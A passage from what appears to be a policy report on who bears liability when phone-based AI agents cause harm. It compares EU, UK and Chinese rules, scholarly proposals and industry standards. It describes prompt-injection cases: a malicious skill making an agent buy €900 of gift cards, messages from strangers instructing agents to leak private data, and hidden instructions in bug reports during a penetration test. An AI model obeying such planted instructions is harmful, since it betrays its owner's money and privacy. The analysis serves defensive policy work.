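An agent that the owner downloads separately is a product with its own date. Under the March draft guidance, the date for software is when a version is first offered, and minor updates don't reset it. A phone bought in 2024 could therefore run a commercial agent that has to meet all the requirements.

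The next table shows how the laws described above would apply to the 2028 phone if they haven't changed by the time of the leak. It compares an agent supplied by the phone's manufacturer with a free, non-commercial open-source agent that the owner installed.

| Law | Manufacturer's agent | Free agent installed by the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer fixes the attack path, reports the leak if it meets the threshold and informs affected users | An individual developer has no duty; a steward may have to report |
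| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer pays only if a defect caused a listed harm, such as a medically recognised psychological injury | The developer is exempt |
| GDPR | The company in control of the processing pays if it broke its duties and caused harm | A cloud provider may be liable for its own processing; if everything ran locally, there may be nobody to claim from |
| AI Act | The agent developer has few duties unless the system is high-risk | Few duties unless the system is high-risk |
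| British product rules | The manufacturer must have published the support period | No duty for the added agent |
| California's device law | Authorities can act if the phone lacked reasonable security features | No duty on the phone manufacturer for the added agent |

When the agent is the manufacturer's own, EU law clearly establishes who must fix the product, but not who bears the losses from the leak. The manufacturer has to fix the product in its third year of use and could face a fine if it doesn't. The owner may get no compensation unless the leak caused a type of harm listed in the directive or the company broke data protection law. The thief is also liable, but the owner may be unable to identify them.

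Almost none of these duties cover the free agent, because its developer doesn't sell it, the marketplace only hosts it, and the phone manufacturer didn't choose it. The manufacturer should arguably have foreseen that owners would install agents, so its risk assessment might have to cover how much access Android gives those agents. That could lead to tighter permissions, but it wouldn't oblige the manufacturer to fix the agent.

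If the free agent uses a paid cloud model, the owner could try to claim that the model itself was defective. They would need to have suffered a harm that the directive covers, and to show that the model caused it rather than the agent's open permissions or a setting they had changed themselves.

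## Proposals for dividing responsibility

If a free AI agent leaks its owner's medical letter, the owner may have nobody to claim compensation from under European law. Legal scholars, standards bodies and industry groups have proposed ways to fill such gaps. Most proposals start from one of five ideas: responsibility belongs to whoever controls the agent, could have prevented the harm most cheaply, profits from the agent, permitted the action, or accepted the duty in a contract. Applying any of these ideas requires deciding who should prevent the harm and who should pay for it, and these may be different parties.

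### Control

Chen Liang heads the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in China. According to Southern Metropolis Daily's *如何管行为、管关系？外滩大会纵论智能体安全坐标与责任边界* (2026), Chen argued at a Shanghai forum in September 2026 that an agent can't be legally responsible, because it neither understands the consequences of its actions nor controls its own behaviour. Chen would trace responsibility to whoever controlled the system's goals, risk thresholds, model training and output review, and would also consider who could prevent the risk and who benefits from the agent's actions.

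*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives another reason not to hold the agent alone responsible. Fines and prison sentences don't deter software that has no money or freedom to lose. A developer could give an agent its own money, but the agent's interests might then conflict with its owner's.

In December 2026, the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University proposed in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily that developers, providers, deployers and users should all have security duties, according to each party's actual ability to control the risk in each case. The traditional approach places the main duties on developers and service providers because they have the most control. Zhao argued that it has become harder to tell who has control, since owners may grant permissions carelessly or break a developer's restrictions, and outsiders may plant malicious text. Under Zhao's proposal, a company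 could not escape its duties by arguing that its technology is neutral or that current technology has limits.

This fits the electricity-bill example, in which several parties control different steps. But when a rule depends on the facts of each case, an owner looking at a permission dialog can't know how a court would later assess their control.

Kolt raises a bigger objection, quoting the legal scholar Matthew Oliver. If responsibility depends on how much control a company exercised, the company can reduce its liability by exercising less. An agent developer could remove the approval step, stop monitoring payments and then argue that the agent acted on its own. The objection is weaker against Zhao's version, which refers to the ability to control, whether or not a company uses it.

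### Prevention

Kolt instead proposes considering each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Evidence would include whether the party has access to safety test results, can change the agent's design or operation, and has technical and financial resources.

Guido Calabresi's "cheapest cost avoider", an older idea from the economics of law, adds a comparison of what it would cost each party to prevent the loss. Suppose an agent has a million owners, and each would need ten seconds a day to check its payments properly. Together they would spend about a million hours a year. If the developer could prevent the same losses with a rule that blocks unfamiliar payees, the rule would almost certainly cost less, even counting the genuine bills it delayed.

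Such comparisons are harder in practice because few records link a defence to losses it prevented. Kolt's two criteria can also point to different parties. A volunteer may be able to fix a flaw in an hour but unable to compensate anyone, while a phone manufacturer may have the money but no access to the agent's code. The first criterion could reasonably apply to security duties and the second to compensation, though a wealthy company could then have to pay for someone else's carelessness.

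Kolt also draws on agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, without claiming that those rules apply directly to AI agents. Under a leading summary of American agency law, a person or company is liable for harm its agent causes while acting within the agent's authority, and for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. A comparable rule for AI agents could apply to the companies that design, deploy and supervise them. An owner who chose an agent despite a clear security warning might also have been careless in selecting it.

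Agency law limits liability to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. This seems to be less of a problem for prompt injection, because a developer can foresee this kind of attack without knowing the exact words an attacker will use.

Another proposal would set a higher standard of care for specialised agents, such as one built to make payments, than for general assistants that can do the same task. Kolt warns that this rule could backfire if large developers avoided specialised agents and left them to companies with fewer resources and weaker security.

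### Benefit

The case for making those who profit pay is that they shouldn't keep the gains from a risky product while others bear the losses. A company can also spread the cost across its customers when losses are rare but serious for the people affected. Under the earlier assumptions for Claude Opus 5, about 22,000 of a million owners would have an agent that obeyed an attacker in a given year. If one in 100 of those owners lost €500, the 220 losses would total €110,000, or 11 cents for each of the million owners.

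However, who benefits from an agent is a poor guide to who should secure it. The owner saves time, the manufacturer sells phones, and a shop may get more orders, but the shop can't stop a text message from misleading the agent. A volunteer may gain almost nothing from writing an agent that causes a large loss. Benefit is therefore a better reason to ask a party to contribute to compensation or insurance than to assign it a particular defence.

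### Permission

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, puts the final responsibility on the user. The argument uses Promise Theory, which studies cooperation between independent parties. Because each party can refuse what another offers, responsibility lies with the one that accepts it. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle and applies it to each step of an agent's work:

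1. The agent accepts the user's request and is responsible for passing it on.
2. The model is responsible for accepting the agent's message and responding.
3. The agent is responsible for acting on the model's recommendation, however bad it is.
4. Each tool is responsible for allowing the agent to use it.
5. The agent is responsible for accepting the tool's result, even if the result is false.
6. The user is responsible for choosing to use the whole chain.

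According to Burgess, terms and conditions also transfer responsibility for safe use to the user, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs. Burgess acknowledges that people often accept them with little thought, and that evidence of negligence could shift the blame. In complicated cases, the outcome would probably be a compromise between several parties.

The argument depends on whether each party can refuse. It holds at step 3, because a runtime can block any tool call, but it is weaker at step 5, because a model may have no reliable way to recognise a false result. The user at step 6 can refuse the product but usually can't inspect the other steps.

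Burgess also imagines that the law might one day treat agents as it treats minors, and later as responsible individuals, which conflicts with Chen's view. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) already gives an agent a share of responsibility. In its example, a user asks an agent to phone someone, but it misunderstands the command. The agent bears the largest share because it carried out the action. The user also bears consequences for approving the call and not noticing the mistake in time. The company may be liable if obvious flaws in its software had severe results.

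This division has two problems. The agent can't pay its share, so the victim may lose that part of the compensation. And the call the user approved was not the one the agent made. Mo is an intern at Huawei's research centre in Singapore, and the other three are researchers there. Huawei sells phones, so it had an interest in the question.

Mo and colleagues also describe a negligence test that suits permissions better. The test is whether a party caused the harm and could reasonably have foreseen it. An owner who lets an agent read messages may help cause a leak. But unless the product explains the danger, many owners wouldn't foresee that a stranger could give the agent instructions in a message.

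Zhao similarly complains that some users clearly can't understand what granting a permission will lead to. Developers and providers should therefore explain the purpose and actual risk of a particular operation in plain language. For a messaging permission, a useful warning might be: "A message from a stranger could cause this assistant to send your private information to someone else."

Even software developers can't meaningfully consent to an agent following instructions they can't see. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test of an assistant that fixes software bugs. A developer starts the assistant by adding a tag to a bug report. The team that built it maintained that anyone who added the tag was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers could hide instructions in a report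 so that a person saw only blank space while the assistant read the full text. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval isn't a reliable security boundary.

Clearer warnings would help, but they could also give companies another way to shift risk to owners tired of reading them. A fairer rule would hold owners responsible for a dangerous choice, such as turning off payment confirmation, if the product had explained the danger and they could easily have avoided it. Companies would remain responsible for risks they could have removed cheaply, even if they had warned owners about them.

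### Contracts

Companies can also divide responsibility by agreement. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to clarify each party's obligations in their contracts with outside suppliers, on matters such as security, performance and data protection. If the contracts leave gaps, the organisation should reconsider whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it might reduce the agent's access to sensitive data.

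The premise is that companies know their own systems well and can agree on a price for the risk. This may work between ZTE and ByteDance, or between an employer and an agent developer. It works much less well for a phone owner, who can only accept the standard terms or do without the product. It also leaves out people who never accepted any terms, such as a friend whose private message leaks from the owner's phone.

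A long chain of contracts can also leave each company responsible for very little. The American industry association TechNet (2026) argues that responsibility for security shouldn't be "diffused across complex supply chains". Contracts between companies would protect owners better if one named company had to answer the owner's claim first and could then recover the other companies' shares from them.

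### Roles in voluntary standards and frameworks

Singapore's framework is for organisations that deploy agents, and it holds them accountable for what those agents do. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added best practices and case studies on topics such as agents from other companies and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine too much, especially when it has worked well before.

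ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025. The standard covers AI systems in general and divides duties mainly between developers and "system operators". It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the standard alone doesn't legally bind a company that hasn't agreed to follow it.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group for companies that develop the most capable models. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes security as a responsibility shared among developers, deployers, tool suppliers, outside services and users. It recommends that guidance for each party cover only the parts of the system that party controls. It also notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions a user grants, which is true but doesn't establish that the user should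 bear the loss.

The American initiative is at an earlier stage and does not yet assign duties to particular parties. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it focuses on agents' security, identity and ability to work together. A January request in the Federal Register (2026) sought comments on agent security, which NIST (2026), the US standards institute, planned to use for voluntary guidelines. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting to agents. Commenters wanted the government to provide practical guidance, promote standards and help organisations share information.

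The roles in these documents don't fit personal devices well. ETSI defines a system operator as a business or organisation, so someone who installs an agent on their own phone counts only as an end-user. If a volunteer wrote that agent, there may be no system operator to keep logs or deliver updates. The ETSI, Singapore and Frontier Model Forum documents also leave phone manufacturers and app stores out of their lists of roles, although both can restrict what an agent does.

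### Duties by stage and party

The table combines the ETSI, Singapore and Frontier Model Forum documents. ETSI uses "developer" for whoever creates or adapts either a model or the system around it, so the table puts model and agent developers together. The manufacturer's column contains binding duties from the EU and China, because manufacturers have no separate role in the voluntary documents.

| Stage | Model and agent developers | Manufacturer | Operator | Owner as user | Where the sources stand |
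|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Limit permissions; tell operators about threats they can't remove | Assess risks (EU) | Choose suitable tasks and limit access | Decide what to use the agent for | Agree on limiting permissions |
| Approval | Test security before release | Have the phone and agent tested together (China) | Test before deployment | No duty | Agree on testing; voluntary documents silent on official approval |
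| Sale | Document limits and likely failures | Provide secure defaults and state when support ends (EU) | Explain the agent's access and limits | Learn what the agent can do | Agree that users need information |
| Use | Build in ways for people to oversee the agent | Report exploited flaws (EU) | Monitor the agent and require approval for risky actions | Review requests and withdraw permissions | Conflict on logs: ETSI requires them, while the Frontier Model Forum recommends them "where appropriate" |
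| Updating | Supply fixes where possible; retest after major changes | Fix flaws without delay (EU); submit agent updates for review (China) | Deliver fixes and announce model changes | No clear duty to install them | Conflict between speed and prior review |
| End of support | Plan for risks that updates can't fix; delete data when retiring a system | Notify users where feasible (EU) | Delete data and settings when retiring a system | No clear duty | Silent on who must restrict an agent on an unsupported phone |

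The documents agree most about the early stages, when a company still controls the product and can test it. They offer less to an owner whose agent and phone come from different companies and stop receiving updates at different times.

IMDA and the Frontier Model Forum also differ in emphasis on human approval. IMDA recommends it for irreversible actions, such as payments, and wants organisations to train approvers and check that their reviews remain effective. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users who click through requests may create only an "illusion of oversight". An employer could follow IMDA's advice, but a phone owner has no one to train them or audit their approvals.

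### One loss with several causes

Suppose an owner lets a commercial agent read messages and make purchases on a four-year-old phone. The phone's manufacturer stopped supplying updates eight months ago. The owner installs a free skill that is advertised as a delivery tracker but contains a malicious program. The program uses an old flaw in the operating system to read a purchase code, and the skill's instructions make the agent spend €900 on gift cards. Three weeks earlier, the agent developer had released an update that stops skills from starting purchases, but the owner had postponed installing it.

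In this example, the €900 theft required the malicious skill, the broad permission, the missed update and the unsupported phone. Removing any one of the four would have prevented the whole loss, so causation alone can't determine how to divide it. Assigning the full loss to each cause would produce a total of €3,600.

An equal split would assign €225 to each cause, but someone would still have to decide who was responsible for each one. The owner granted the permission, postponed the update and kept using the old phone. If held responsible for all three, the owner would owe €675. But the agent developer designed the permission and the manufacturer ended support, so the owner would owe much less if those causes were attributed to them instead.

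| Principle | Who would probably bear most of the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The skill's author, then the agent developer and the owner | The author wrote the attack; the developer decided what skills could do; the owner could have limited the agent's access |
| Cheapest prevention | The agent developer or the skill marketplace | One default rule or one effective check could protect many owners |
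| Benefit | The thief, then the companies that earned money from the agent or phone | They gained from the theft or the product |
| Permission | The owner | The owner allowed purchases and installed the skill |
| Contract | Whoever the terms name, often the owner | The owner probably accepted terms that limited the companies' responsibility |

The thief should repay the whole €900, but the owner may never find them. Among the other parties, the case for holding the agent developer responsible is strongest, because its default settings could have prevented skills from starting purchases. The owner's delay in installing the update also matters if the developer clearly labelled it as an urgent security fix. The marketplace would deserve more blame if it had kept offering the skill after receiving a warning about it.

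Small changes to the facts could alter this judgement. If the update didn't work on the old phone, the owner couldn't have installed it, and the developer should perhaps have turned off purchases on that model. If the manufacturer had promised five years of updates but stopped early, it would have broken a promise the owner relied on. If the owner had removed a €50 spending limit after a clear warning, they could reasonably bear more of the loss.

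Control helps establish what each party could do, and the cost of prevention helps decide what each should have done. Permission is less useful by itself, because a person may have given it carelessly or may have had no other way to make the agent work. How much each party gained matters mainly if the others can't pay.

### Logs as proof

None of these distinctions helps an owner who can't prove what happened. Zhao therefore proposes keeping logs and auditing agents' behaviour. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two American industry coalitions similarly recommend durable records that separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

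Investigators of the €900 theft would need the owner's request, the skill's instructions, the agent's tool calls and the exact wording of any approval request. They would also need the versions of the agent, skill and operating system, and the date the owner first saw the update. A record showing only that a valid agent made an authorised purchase would tend to support the company's case against the owner.

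Kolt points out that software can record its actions automatically and in more detail than a person could. But a model's written explanation of its reasoning may not accurately reflect how it reached a decision, so investigators should rely more on the text the model received and the actions the runtime carried out.

Those records could contain bank codes, medical letters and messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that preserves users' privacy as an unsolved research problem. A detailed log would also help a thief, who might otherwise have to search several apps for the same information.

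One option is to store a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a message, instead of the message. If the owner still had the message, investigators could confirm that it was the one the agent read. But they couldn't use the hash to recover a message that the sender or owner had deleted. Hashing also hides short secrets poorly, because a thief could calculate the hashes of all one million possible six-digit codes and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before calculating the hash would prevent this, unless the thief also obtained that value.

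A reasonable compromise would be to keep a full log on the device for a limited time, prevent the agent from changing it, and let the owner release the relevant part after a loss. The developer could keep a separate record of software versions and updates without collecting the messages. The log would still be incomplete if an attacker's instruction stayed in the agent's memory longer than the log was kept. Someone would also have to decide whether other people who share the phone may read the log.

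### Volunteer developers

ETSI counts individuals as developers, so a volunteer following the standard would need to test the agent's security, publish a policy for reporting flaws and prepare a plan for incidents. The volunteer may have to do all these tasks after work, while a large company can assign them to a security team. ETSI acknowledges that some duties apply less to systems involving open-source models and refers readers to a separate guide.

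The App Association, which represents app developers, warned that rules designed for the largest companies could shut out small ones, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Several other industry groups also asked for voluntary guidance. Their members would bear much of the cost of binding rules, so the request isn't surprising, but the problem for small developers is real.

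Exempting volunteers completely would leave owners with the risk. Kolt's criteria suggest giving volunteers partial responsibility, because they can often prevent some harm cheaply even if they lack the money to repair it. A volunteer could provide safe default settings, an address for reporting flaws and a clear notice when maintenance stops. A company that sells the agent, installs it on phones or earns money from distributing it could take on the more expensive testing and compensation.

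This arrangement would still leave out agents that nobody distributes commercially. An owner who installs such an agent from the project's website may be the only person able to limit its permissions and yet not know how. A system vendor could help by offering a restricted mode that prevents unfamiliar agents from making payments or reading security codes. Some experienced users would object to the restriction, so they would need a way to remove it.

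### After support ends

The voluntary documents give little guidance for when a company stops fixing a product. ETSI's end-of-life principle covers the secure disposal of data and models, but the owner of an abandoned agent may need more than that, because the agent's permissions and logins may still work if it remains on the phone. ETSI also requires developers to have contingency plans for when they can't provide updates, but it doesn't specify what those plans should contain.

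When a manufacturer stops supporting a phone, the agent developer may be the company best able to limit the danger, because it can still update its own app and check which version of the operating system the phone has. On phones with serious unpatched flaws, it could stop the agent from making payments or reading security codes but keep less risky functions, such as setting reminders. This would be cheaper for the owner than buying a new phone and safer than leaving every permission in place.

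Turning the agent off completely could harm users, especially those who find touchscreens hard to use. The developer should therefore warn users before removing functions and explain which ones will remain. A manufacturer that preinstalled the agent could share the cost, since it chose the agent and decided when to stop updating the phone.

If the agent's developer shuts down, the manufacturer or system vendor may have to withdraw the agent's special permissions, and the app store can stop offering it to new users. Companies that run connected services, such as email providers, can cancel the agent's access to users' accounts. Before shutting down, the developer should give these companies enough information to identify that access, or let another organisation take over the software.

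Compensation is harder to arrange after a company has closed. For some risky actions, Mo and colleagues recommend choosing AI services with sufficient insurance. Insurance could still pay an owner, but only if the policy covered claims made after the developer closed. A developer could buy this cover while it still had customers, and a small charge to each owner might pay for it.
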